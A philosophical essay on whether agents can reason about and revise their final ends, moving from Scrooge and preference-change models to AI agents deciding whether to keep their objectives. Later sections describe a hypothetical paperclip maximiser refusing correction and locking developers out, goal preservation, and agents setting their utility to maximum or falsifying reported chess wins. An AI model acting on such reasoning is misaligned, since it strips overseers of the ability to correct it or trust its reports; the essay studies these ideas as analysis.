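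Even for an agent who does care about goodness, the argument from the seminar is harder to treat as evidence than the week on the ward. The student could estimate how likely she was to hate that week if medicine suited her, because she knew something about people who enjoy their work. To conditionalise on the argument, she would need to estimate how likely she was to find it convincing if usefulness matters more than enjoyment, and how likely if it doesn't. It is hard to see how she could estimate either without already having some idea of what makes an argument about ends a good one.

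## Scrooge and the revision of what is wanted for its own sake

In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge is a rich, solitary businessman who despises Christmas. Ghosts visit him overnight, and by morning he cares more about company and kindness than about money. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, observes that we think Scrooge's fundamental values have changed and that he is the better for it. If both are true, Scrooge is the example the fixed-end objection needs, because he has improved his final ends, which a maximiser whose utility function counted only money could never do by conditionalising.

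The ghosts give Scrooge plenty of information, including that his clerk's small son will probably die and that nobody will mourn Scrooge himself. But someone who cared only about money would find none of this important. Either Scrooge already cared about such things, or something besides learning the facts made him care.

### Hume's dilemma

Petersen sets out an argument, which he calls *Hume's dilemma*, that nobody can learn a final end. If Scrooge had a reason to stop valuing money for its own sake, then money must have failed by some standard he accepted, such as happiness, and that standard was his real final end all along. If he had no reason, the change was arbitrary and he didn't learn anything.

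A change can lack a reason and still have an intelligible cause. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in social events after a letter tells her of a death. She learns something from the letter, but not that parties would bring her less of something else she wants. Neither change is random, but a blow to the head might have had the same effect, so finding a cause doesn't show that the new ends are better supported than the old ones. This half of the dilemma holds if "arbitrary" means "not supported by reasons".

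The other half is weaker, because it assumes that any standard an agent uses to correct an end must itself be an end. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine that Logan prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe. When he notices this, he also comes to prefer Melville to Goethe, which keeps his preferences transitive. He applies transitivity as a standard, but he doesn't read novels in order to be transitive. The same goes for reasoning about means. When the traveller to Zurich cancelled her flight, she applied the rule of maximising expected utility, but following that rule was not another of her ends. If it had been, she would have needed a further rule to tell her how to pursue it.

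So the dilemma doesn't prove that we can't reason about final ends, but it does make it hard to say what that reasoning could be, because the standard must not be an end and yet must have enough content to favour company over money. Transitivity has too little content to do this. If Logan had already preferred Goethe to Melville, transitivity would have required him to change at least one of his three preferences, but it wouldn't have determined which.

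### Constant tastes and acquired skills

Another response is that Scrooge had the same final end all along. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat everyone this way. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

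They distinguish the goods people buy from the "commodities" people really want, which people produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. One such commodity is the appreciation of music. An hour of listening produces more appreciation for a listener with more "music capital", which she builds up by listening. Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 4 to her, and an hour of cards is worth 6. As a novice she gets one unit from an hour of music, so she plays cards. After a year of concerts she gets two units, worth 8, so she listens to music instead. The value of appreciation to her hasn't changed, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for music. She switches because each unit now takes her half as long to produce.

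Heroin has the opposite effect. On Stigler and Becker's account, users want euphoria, and each dose reduces their capacity to produce it later. Suppose a user wants eight units of euphoria a day and is reluctant to accept less. One dose produces eight units at first, but only four a year later. Even if he then settles for six units, he will need one and a half doses. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though what he wants hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker also explain changes in fashion without a change in tastes. They think people who follow fashion have a constant desire for social distinction, but what confers distinction keeps changing because other people are competing for it.

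Economists can check the consequences of these explanations. If heroin users insist on nearly the same amount of euphoria whatever it costs, a higher price will make them spend more without greatly reducing their use. If people buy fashionable clothes for distinction, a person's efforts to stand out should increase more when everyone's income rises than when only hers does, because her neighbours' spending makes her less distinguished. Stigler and Becker admit that their general thesis has no direct proof, and they want readers to judge it by its results. They even call it trivial in one respect, since it only urges economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible.

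Scrooge might similarly be explained as a man who always wanted happiness, but was so unused to company that he got more happiness from an evening with his accounts. This explanation would fit a man whose nephew gradually wins him over at a series of dinners better than it fits Dickens's Scrooge, who changes overnight. However, the ghosts might have corrected Scrooge's beliefs about what would make him happy.

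But we introduced the constant taste only after seeing the change. A desire for happiness explains why Scrooge was mean on Christmas Eve and generous on Christmas Day, but it would have explained his behaviour equally well if he had woken up meaner than ever. A taste compatible with every possible change can't show that his ends stayed the same. To be informative, the explanation has to imply something else about Scrooge. For example, if he values company only because it makes him happy, he should return to his accounts on learning that they would make him happier after all. If he would keep visiting his clerk's family anyway, he wasn't seeking their company for the sake of happiness.

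Strohmaier and Messerli argue more generally against explaining away every apparent change in preference. They quote Richard Bradley's reply to Stigler and Becker that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. Models with changing preferences are also more general, because constant preferences are a special case of them. And since preferences presumably depend on the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin, growing up or pregnancy never altered them directly. Strohmaier and Messerli still recommend looking for explanations like Stigler and Becker's, because it is too easy to explain puzzling behaviour by saying that someone's tastes have changed.

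Even if Stigler and Becker were right about everyone, their view would be an odd defence of the updating reply, because it implies that people's utility functions are constant, like the maximiser's. The maximiser would then lack no ability that people have, because people couldn't revise their final ends either.

### Making a vague end definite

Petersen's own complaint about "Scrooge always wanted happiness" is that happiness is too vague an end to help much. He quotes Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good seems a platitude, and that we still need a clearer account of what it is. *Specificationism* is the view that some practical reasoning consists in giving such an account, by making an overly abstract end more definite. Petersen names papers by Aurel Kolnai (1962) and David Wiggins (1975) as its key sources, and Henry Richardson defended a version at length in *Practical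 Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994).

Suppose Scrooge has always wanted to do well in life, and has taken this to mean dying as rich as possible. The last ghost shows him some businessmen discussing a rich man who has just died. One of them will go to the funeral only if there is lunch. Before Scrooge realises that he is the dead man, he can ask whether this man did well in life. He finds he can't say yes, although the man met Scrooge's definition perfectly.

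So Scrooge tries defining doing well as being popular instead. But a rich man could be popular with people who only wanted his money, and Scrooge wouldn't call that doing well either. He then considers defining it as being useful to people he is fond of and enjoying their company. He can find no objection to this for now, so he adopts it.

Scrooge asks what would count as doing well, never what would cause him to do well, and he tests each answer against cases. His reasoning is defeasible because each definition seems acceptable until he thinks of a case that it gets wrong. Living the life he settles on is what doing well consists in, rather than a means to it.

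Strohmaier and Messerli describe a device of Bradley's that helps to relate this to utilities. It represents someone whose preferences are unsettled as a group of "avatars", each with complete and definite utilities. The person prefers one thing to another only if all her avatars do. Two avatars might represent someone who wants to do well in life but hasn't worked out what that means:

| Life | First avatar | Second avatar |
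|---|---|---|
| Rich and loved | 10 | 10 |
| Rich and alone | 8 | 2 |
| Modest and loved | 3 | 9 |
| Poor and alone | 0 | 0 |

The avatars agree on which life is best and which is worst but disagree on how to rank the two in between, so this person has no settled preference between those two. This violates *completeness*, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. She satisfies it once she has worked out what she means by doing well and dropped one of the avatars.

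Scrooge begins differently, since he has lived by the first column for years. He has to reopen a settled question, and he can because he still has the vague end that the first column was supposed to make definite. In a sense, Hume's dilemma is right that another end was in the background all along. But that end didn't determine how he should rank complete lives, and his ranking has changed from the first column to the second. A maximiser that has the first column as its utility function, and nothing else, has no vaguer end to return to, so the funeral would give it no reason to change the numbers.

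A defender of the updating reply could add the background end to the model, so that the agent is unsure which column correctly describes doing well and treats the funeral as evidence. But this raises the same difficulty as the philosophy seminar. The agent could hardly conditionalise on the funeral without already judging the dead man's life, and that judgement is what we hoped to explain.

### Coherence as a standard

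If Scrooge isn't measuring his definitions against a further end, something else must make one better than another. Petersen suggests overall coherence, which he considers substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. An agent that reasons this way tries to make its beliefs and possible ends fit together, and treats them all as open to revision. In Petersen's examples, an agent that wants to make paperclips can't coherently both require and forbid very small ones, or aim to make them from a material it believes doesn't exist.

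Those are outright conflicts. More often, the parts of someone's outlook support one another to different degrees. Suppose Scrooge is convinced that his years in the counting-house were well spent, which supports putting money first with a weight of 3. He is also convinced that the Christmas party his old employer, Fezziwig, gave for his staff was worth far more than it cost, which supports putting company first with a weight of 2. So he puts money first. The funeral then convinces him that the dead man did badly in life, which adds a weight of 2 in favour of company. Company now outweighs money by 4 to 3 and becomes his end, so he can no longer think that his years in the counting-house were well spent.

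On this account, even a conclusion about a final end can be defeated. If Scrooge found out that the ghost had invented the party, the support for company would fall to 2, and money would again have more support. The discovery would undercut his conversion without giving him a new reason to value money.

A Humean can say that Scrooge has only weighed two things he already wanted, money and company, as any maximiser does. Weighing two ends leaves the value of each unchanged, so on this account Scrooge would go back to hoarding with his old enthusiasm if he had to live alone. If hoarding would no longer seem worthwhile to him even then, he has changed how much he values money itself. He seems to have done so in the story, since he is ashamed of how he used to live.

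Using coherence as a standard for deciding what to value is different from having it as a new fixed end. If coherence were Scrooge's end, he would do well to take a drug on Christmas morning that made him forget Fezziwig and the funeral, because his remaining convictions would all support money. But if coherence is the standard by which he decides what to value, the drug wouldn't answer his question. Similarly, someone who wants consistent beliefs about a murder doesn't get closer to knowing who did it by forgetting half the evidence.

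Someone could build a machine that acted to maximise a coherence score, and the fixed-end objection would apply to it. Against Scrooge, a proponent could say only that his method of reasoning stays the same while his ends change. But if a constant method counts as a constant end, people have fixed ends too, and the objection is no longer specific to maximisers. The method may also change. Petersen quotes Millgram's remark that coherence is itself a vague concept, which we should expect to need specification.

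Petersen's example from AI is less helpful to him. He discusses a proposal in which a system starts without a definite utility function, assigns probabilities to many candidates, and acts on their weighted average. He counts this as coherence reasoning because the system uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out. But the system needs a "value criterion" to determine which candidate is correct. If that criterion never changes, Hume's dilemma applies, and satisfying the criterion was the system's end from the start.

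Coherence is also a seriously limited standard. A miser who gave his years in the counting-house a weight of 5 would hear the same story, remain a miser, and be just as coherent as Scrooge. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise the world's suffering. Coherence can justify Scrooge's change of ends by appeal to convictions he already had, but it doesn't explain why those convictions are better than Caligula's.

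### A standard that develops in use

Scrooge abandons one way of life for another, but people may also revise their ends by continuing with what they are doing. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) uses research mathematics as its example. Mathematics doesn't fit easily with the idea that an end is the point at which an action is complete, because it has no last step, even though a single proof does. Candace Vogler holds a view of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* illustrates with making a salad, where chopping the nuts is a step towards the finished dish.

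Grietzer relies on Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many virtues a piece of mathematics can have, such as rigour and elegance, but he thinks the best work is also part of a larger story that leads to further good work of many kinds. Mathematicians sometimes sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what.

An expected-utility theorist can reconstruct this with a utility function that assigns a value to each mathematical achievement and a causal theory that predicts which achievements will lead to others. Suppose a polished theorem has a value of 5 and leads to no further work. A clumsy one has a value of 2 but a 0.4 chance of leading to later work worth 20.

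EU(polished theorem) = 5
EU(clumsy theorem) = 2 + 0.4 · 20 = 10

The mathematician should work on the clumsy theorem. Her sense that it is promising is her estimate of the probability, 0.4, and the utility, 20.

Grietzer thinks this reconstruction is possible but artificial and misleading. If being part of a larger story reliably leads to elegant proofs and strong theorems, the theorist will conclude that the story matters only as a means to them, and that valuing it separately would count the same thing twice. Because each kind of good mathematics tends to produce the others, Tao instead tentatively suggests that they may all be aspects of a single quality. Grietzer compares this to health. A healthy tiger tends to stay healthy, and that tendency is part, though not all, of what we mean by calling it healthy.

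He adds that good work improves mathematicians' grasp of the standard by which they judge it. This is harder to fit into the reconstruction than the choice between the two theorems. After twenty years in the field, the mathematician may come to think that the clumsy theorem was worth 8 in itself, not because it had more consequences than she expected, but because she now sees a depth in it that she couldn't appreciate as a student. Either her original utility function assigned it 8, and so included judgements she could not yet make, or it assigned it 2 and has since changed.

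The theorist can answer that the student always wanted to do good mathematics and has learnt more about what that is. Tao's suggestion that a single notion of quality lies behind the different virtues favours this answer, because such a notion sounds like something for mathematicians to discover. Grietzer's case is stronger if the practice partly determines what counts as good, because then the student had no complete standard to be wrong about. Mathematics alone doesn't settle which view is correct, and Grietzer doesn't show that the theorist's reconstruction would ever recommend the wrong theorem.

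It also isn't enough for a practice to sustain itself. Scrooge's business did so for decades, since each shrewd deal gave him more money and more skill for the next one. His standards of shrewdness no doubt became more refined, but he had to step outside his practice to see what was wrong with it. Grietzer says that producing more good mathematics is not a full definition of good mathematics, and the same must hold for living well.

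### What the axioms leave open

So far, "maximiser" has meant an agent with a constant utility function, but the axioms of expected-utility theory don't require this. The axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, apply to an agent's preferences at a single time. On Christmas Eve, Scrooge prefers being rich and alone to being modest and loved, and on Christmas Day he has the opposite preference. Each set of preferences can satisfy every axiom, and no axiom connects the two sets.

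Dietrich and List prove a result that illustrates this. In their model, an agent has a different preference ordering for each set of considerations that might motivate her, and each ordering ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function. She can therefore obey expected-utility theory before and after a fundamental change in her preferences, with different utilities each time. They suspect that theorists have insisted on constant preferences mainly because there was no equally elegant model of changing ones.

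The fixed-end objection therefore applies to the usual model of a maximiser, which assumes fixed ends. Someone who accepts only the axioms can agree that Scrooge's ends changed and still say that he maximised expected utility throughout. The weakness of this reply is that the axioms would equally have allowed him to change from a generous man into a miser, or to alternate between the two.

A case that Petersen takes from Derek Parfit and Sharon Street shows how little the axioms rule out. Hortense cares about her pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that she is indifferent to anything that will happen to her on a future Tuesday. Suppose an anaesthetic costs 1 and an operation without it involves pain worth −50. On Friday she books an operation for the following Tuesday and declines the anaesthetic, because she sees no reason to pay 1 to avoid a pain she doesn't care about. When Tuesday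 comes, it is no longer a future Tuesday, so the operation is worth −50 to her and she cancels it. If she foresees this, she may have to hire people to take her to the hospital by force.

Hortense maximises expected utility on both days. Petersen thinks it is natural to say that her final ends change twice a week, and that her plans don't treat her as a single agent who persists through time. We won't find what is wrong with her by checking her preferences one day at a time. A ban on all changes in final ends would rule out both Hortense and Scrooge. We would need a principle that distinguishes his single change, which he can defend afterwards, from her twice-weekly reversals.

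### Models of preference change

Several formal models drop the assumption of constancy, so they might be expected to supply such a principle. A model could allow for Scrooge's change of ends, explain what brought it about, or justify it by showing that his new ends are more reasonable than his old ones.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models that allow progressively more to change. In the first, only the agent's information changes, as in ordinary conditionalisation. In the second, her prior beliefs can change as well. The third, *generalised conditioning*, also allows changes in her fundamental desires. Strohmaier and Messerli give its rule for desires. Let V be the agent's old desirabilities, W her new ones, and Q her new probabilities, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. Then for any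 proposition B:

W(B) = Σ [V(B given Aᵢ) + W(Aᵢ)] · Q(Aᵢ given B), summed over every Aᵢ.

Here V(B given Aᵢ) measures how much better or worse B makes things if Aᵢ is true. Suppose B is the proposition that Scrooge accepts his nephew's invitation to dinner. Accepting loses him work worth 1 to him, whichever old age follows. He thinks that if he accepts, he has a 0.9 chance of an old age among friends and a 0.1 chance of a solitary one. At first, an old age among friends is worth −2 to him and a solitary one 0.5. After his conversion, they are worth 4 and −1. His probabilities stay the same.

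Before: V(accept) = 0.9 · (−1 − 2) + 0.1 · (−1 + 0.5) = −2.75
After: W(accept) = 0.9 · (−1 + 4) + 0.1 · (−1 − 1) = 2.5

Scrooge would have been unhappy to learn on Christmas Eve that he was going to dinner, but he welcomes the news on Christmas Day. The rule determines what his new attitude to friends implies for dinner, and it could do the same for his clerk's wages or a gift to charity. It permits a change of final ends and explains how his other preferences should follow, but it takes the new attitude as an input and doesn't explain or justify the change.

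In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats preference change as judgement and making up one's mind. That sounds like what Scrooge does when he thinks about the funeral, but the formula would work the same way for any other judgement. Sven Ove Hansson's model also starts from a given change, and then requires the agent to keep her new preferences as similar as possible to the old ones. Grüne-Yanoff (2011) says in *Preference change and conservatism* that people often read both models as advice on how to revise preferences. Even as advice, they apply only once some preference has changed, so a conservative rule wouldn't have helped Scrooge decide whether to start caring about company. It would only have required him to change his other preferences as little as he could.

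Dietrich and List come closer to an explanation. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, of which only some are *motivationally salient*, meaning that they influence the agent's preferences. If S is the set of salient dimensions, the utility of an option x is:

u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over every dimension j in S.

Suppose Scrooge values a rich and solitary life at 8 for money and −6 for company, and a modest life among friends at 3 and 6. While only money is salient, the solitary life wins by 8 to 3. When company becomes salient too, the modest life wins by 9 to 2. Scrooge needn't have learnt or overlooked anything. The car renter hadn't thought of his chairman, whereas Scrooge had always known he was alone but hadn't been moved by it.

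The model doesn't explain why a dimension becomes salient, so its explanation is incomplete. It also applies to changes for the worse, such as Dietrich and List's example of a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about poverty without forgetting anything he knew about it. In the model, the values themselves never change, so Scrooge's −6 and 6 for company must have been there before he attended to them. This brings back the half of Hume's dilemma on which his real ends were constant. Strohmaier and Messerli raise a similar problem for a later version of the theory and conclude that it doesn't account for truly fundamental change.

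Strohmaier and Messerli model why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. Two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die, and neither learns anything new from it, but only Doyle switches to physics. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris is more *committed* to her preference, meaning that only a more intense experience would change it. This might explain why it took several ghosts to change Scrooge. But commitment makes bad preferences harder to change as well as good ones, and an intense experience isn't necessarily a good reason to change a preference.

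Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) addresses the different problem of how to choose when you expect your values to change. He proposes that you maximise the expectation of a weighted average of the utilities of your past, present and future selves. Suppose Scrooge knows on Christmas Eve that he is about to change, and someone offers him a contract that would fill his evenings with profitable work. The contract has a utility of 6 for his present self and −4 for his future self. If he gives the two selves equal weight, the average is 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−4) = 1, and he should sign. If he gives his future self a weight of 0.7, it is 0.3 · 6 + 0.7 · (−4) = −1, and he shouldn't. This method takes the change as given, so Scrooge can use it to prepare for the change but not to judge whether it would be an improvement.

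None of these models justifies Scrooge's change of ends. Another miser might acquire the same new utilities from a blow to the head. Bradley's formula would yield the same new preferences for both men, and Pettigrew's would yield the same advice for both before the change. But the two cases differ in a way that matters for defeasibility, because Scrooge would have reason to reconsider what he now values if he learned that the ghosts had deceived him about Fezziwig and the funeral. The other man never had an argument for his new values, so he would have none to re-examine even if he learned all about his injury.

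## An artificial agent deciding whether to keep its objective

Unlike Scrooge, an AI agent might have to decide whether to have its ends changed, because its developers propose a new objective or because it discovers how to edit its own code. If the agent is a maximiser with a constant utility function, this is a choice between acts like any other.

The standard example is a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. Suppose its developers want to make it maximise staples instead. If it keeps its present objective, it expects to make 100 paperclips. If it accepts the new one, it expects to make 5 paperclips before the change takes effect and 100 staples afterwards.

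EU(keep) = 100
EU(accept) = 5

The agent refuses because staples add nothing to the number of clips. It would also give up as many as 95 clips to prevent the change, so it should lock the developers out if doing so means 20 fewer clips.

Even this refusal is defeasible. Suppose the agent learns that if it refuses, it will be shut down with probability q before it has made any clips. Keeping its objective is now worth (1 − q) · 100, so accepting is better if q is above 0.95. Evidence can therefore lead the agent to give up its objective, but only by showing that giving it up will produce more clips. Evidence about whether clips are worth having would not affect its decision.

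The fixed-end objection is stronger here than in Scrooge's case. The axioms allowed his utilities to change overnight, but the paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent any such change in its own.

### Goal preservation and its exceptions

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive towards *goal preservation*, or acting to keep its present objective from changing. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though filing them helps people achieve many of their goals.

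Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. He treats this as one case of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means are useful for almost any final goal. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals. He expects an intelligent agent to change those routinely as it learns more, so he accepts the updating reply for them.

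He thinks goal preservation may even be more basic than survival for software. An agent that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

Bostrom also says that an agent might deliberately change its final goals to win trust. Suppose a supplier will provide wire for 60 more clips, but only to an agent that has verifiably made keeping its agreements a final goal, and keeping them will mean making 10 fewer clips. The agent then gets 150 clips if it changes its goals and 100 if it doesn't. Other people may also care what goals the agent has, which can give it a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate them. The developers' threat of shutdown is an example.

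Another exception arises when storing part of the utility function uses more resources than that part is expected to return. Suppose one part deals with clips on other planets and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever making a difference of 50 clips. Keeping it adds 0.05 expected clips, so the agent should delete it if storing it means making 0.2 fewer clips. Finally, an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

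In all these cases the agent's present goals recommend the change. A maximiser can therefore replace its end as a means to those goals, but not on the grounds that the end was mistaken. The agent that aims to become compassionate comes closest to doing the latter, though it already values compassion in a way that Scrooge apparently didn't.

Bostrom's human example is harder to classify. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that she will value the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly value it yet. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in this way, or may want experiences of parenthood that also bring about the change. On either explanation, her present ends support the new one, as Hume's dilemma would lead us to expect.

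### Which objective judges the future

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the argument for a fixed utility function on the assumptions that the agent cares only about maximising the function and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter it. These assumptions do not specify which function the agent uses to judge what happens after the alteration.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study how much depends on this. In their model, the agent acts, receives an observation and acts again, indefinitely. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. (In another version, the second part selects the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, directly.) The agent can make any change at any time,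 which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

V = expected value of u(h₁) + γ · u(h₂) + γ² · u(h₃) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories up to each successive step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function they substitute for u and in whether they foresee how a change of objective will affect their actions. The table compares these agents in the paperclip example, without the discount γ.

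| Agent | Objective that judges the future | What it expects to make after accepting | Value of keeping | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Staples | 100 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Clips, as before | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Staples | 100 | 5 |

The *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by whatever objective it will have at the time. A staple maximiser values 100 staples as much as a clip maximiser values 100 clips, so the hedonistic agent is indifferent to the developers' offer. It would do better to adopt an objective that gives every outcome the highest possible score, and Everitt and colleagues prove that always doing so is optimal for it. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. After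 that, it has no reason to play well and only has to stop anyone from restoring the old objective.

The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present objective but doesn't foresee that a new objective will change its behaviour. It expects to keep making clips either way, so it is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification makes no difference to the value such an agent calculates. It could therefore accidentally ruin its own ability to make clips, even though making them is its only objective.

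Only the *realistic* agent refuses. It judges the offer by its present objective and predicts that it will make staples if it accepts. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. Bill Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only changes that are harmless by its original objective.

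They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the function the agent maximises. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the evidence its objective depends on. A realistic agent playing chess wouldn't set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chess program to report that it had won.

So goal preservation follows when an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present objective. Maximising a score and being able to change itself aren't enough. A decision theorist can fairly reply that "maximising expected utility" normally means judging foreseen effects in this way. The realistic agent treats a staple-making successor much as Hortense, on Friday, treated her Tuesday self.

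The realistic agent is hard to correct for the same reason that it is reliable. If the developers wrote down the wrong objective, the agent has a reason to resist their attempts to fix it. Everitt and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, as a failure of *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. They also note that the agent may turn off its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

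### Abandoning a goal and failing to pursue it

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. People who expect AI agents to preserve their goals usually assume only means-rationality, because they want their prediction to hold whatever an agent's goals are. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

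Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She doesn't refuse any cake while she has the goal, and means-rationality doesn't require her to eat cake after she abandons it. So she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

If someone intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, but doesn't intend the means, her attitudes conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" interpretation, on which she can resolve the conflict by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up her belief about the means. It also reports the objection that giving up the belief merely to escape the conflict seems less rational than either of the other responses. But if dropping the end is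 a legitimate way to resolve the conflict, it is less obvious why an agent should have to keep its objective.

The natural reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. The critic says she is then failing to take a necessary means to her end.

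Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means it gives up is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has it. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it later fails to achieve the goal. Marian would have been irrational to throw away her paint on the first day, even if a bang on the head had made her lose interest in the wall that night.

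The critic seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, because losing interest in the wall won't make it blue. But her goal might be conditional, so that she wants to paint the wall on any day she still wants it painted. In that case, losing the goal does not frustrate it. The same distinction applies to the paperclip maximiser. If its utility is the number of clips, accepting the new objective lowers its utility by 95. If its utility is minus the number of clips it fails to make while clips are its objective, its utility may be 0 whether or not it keeps the objective.

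Another commenter raises this point about Ronya, proposing that she wants to minimise the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. Southan responds that once she has abandoned the goal, her refusals are failures judged by "the goal" but not by "her goal". That is a coherent position about what it takes to have a goal, but it doesn't fit the usual expected-utility model, in which the number of clips determines an outcome's value whether or not the agent still cares about clips when the outcome arrives. Seth Herd objects in the same discussion that a goal without the motivating force of a desire is not what most people mean by a goal.

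Several commenters suspect that the argument works only for *myopic* agents, which consider only the next step. A myopic clip maximiser might accept the new objective if that produced the same number of clips today. One that plans two steps ahead would usually refuse, because it would then make staples tomorrow. Southan denies that the argument is about myopia or any particular utility function. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and claims only that abandoning the goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

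Southan says the paper has a "narrow target" and finds it plausible that AI agents might preserve their goals for other reasons. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't predict that an agent will give up its goal. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that when an agent's desires are randomly selected, instrumental rationality still biases its choices towards preserving them. Such a bias could matter a good deal in practice without being a requirement of rationality.

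### An objective the agent has to learn or restate

Developers can avoid some of the trouble by making the agent uncertain about its objective. Suppose its utility function counts the items it makes that people want, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to their wanting clips and 0.4 to their wanting staples. It can make 100 of either, so without more information it would make clips, with an expected utility of 60. If it can first ask its developers, whose answer it expects to be right 90% of the time, following their answer has an expected utility of 90, so it has a reason to let them correct it. If they say "staples", the probability of staples rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86, and it makes staples. But the agent is revising an estimate, while its initial probabilities and its rule for learning from what people say stay fixed. If those probabilities gave no weight to the possibility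 that people want neither clips nor staples, conditionalisation could never lead it to that conclusion. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if learning replaces the agent's utility function instead of updating an estimate, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because it judges each change by the objective it had before the change.

An agent may also have to restate its objective because its concepts have changed. Peter de Blanc discusses this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An *ontology* here is the set of states or objects the agent uses to model the world, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old utility function is no longer well defined. Suppose the paperclip maximiser used to classify every piece of wire as a clip, worth 1, or as scrap, worth 0. Its new model describes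 the exact shape and stiffness of the wire and has no category of clips. De Blanc proposes looking for a probabilistic map between the states of the two models that preserves the effects of actions as well as possible, and using it to transfer the utilities. If the map treats a half-bent piece as a clip with a weight of 0.7, the piece is worth 0.7. But another map might fit about as well and give it a weight of 0.4. Suppose the agent has enough wire for either 100 half-bent pieces or 60 perfect clips, which are worth 60. On the first map it should make the half-bent pieces, which are worth 70. On the second they are worth only 40, so it should make the perfect clips.

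The agent can't use its old objective to choose between these maps, because that objective assigned no utilities to the new states. The car renter had a similar problem when he had to value an audit he had never considered, but the agent's problem is more serious because it has to replace the outcomes it already valued as well as add new ones. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't help, since it assumes that every utility function applies to the same set of histories. An agent that changes its concepts needs a standard for what counts as keeping the same objective, and setting that standard looks rather like specifying an end. The agent has to work out what being a paperclip consists in, much as Scrooge had to work out what doing well in life consisted in.

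### Whether to model AI agents as maximisers

Advanced AI systems may or may not be the type of agent these results describe. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges the assumption that they will be in a 2022 LessWrong post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Nostalgebraist thinks discussions of AI risk often assume that such a system will have one final goal, that its own reasoning will never change this goal, and that an outermost process will direct all its abilities towards it. He calls a system with this structure a "wrapper-mind".

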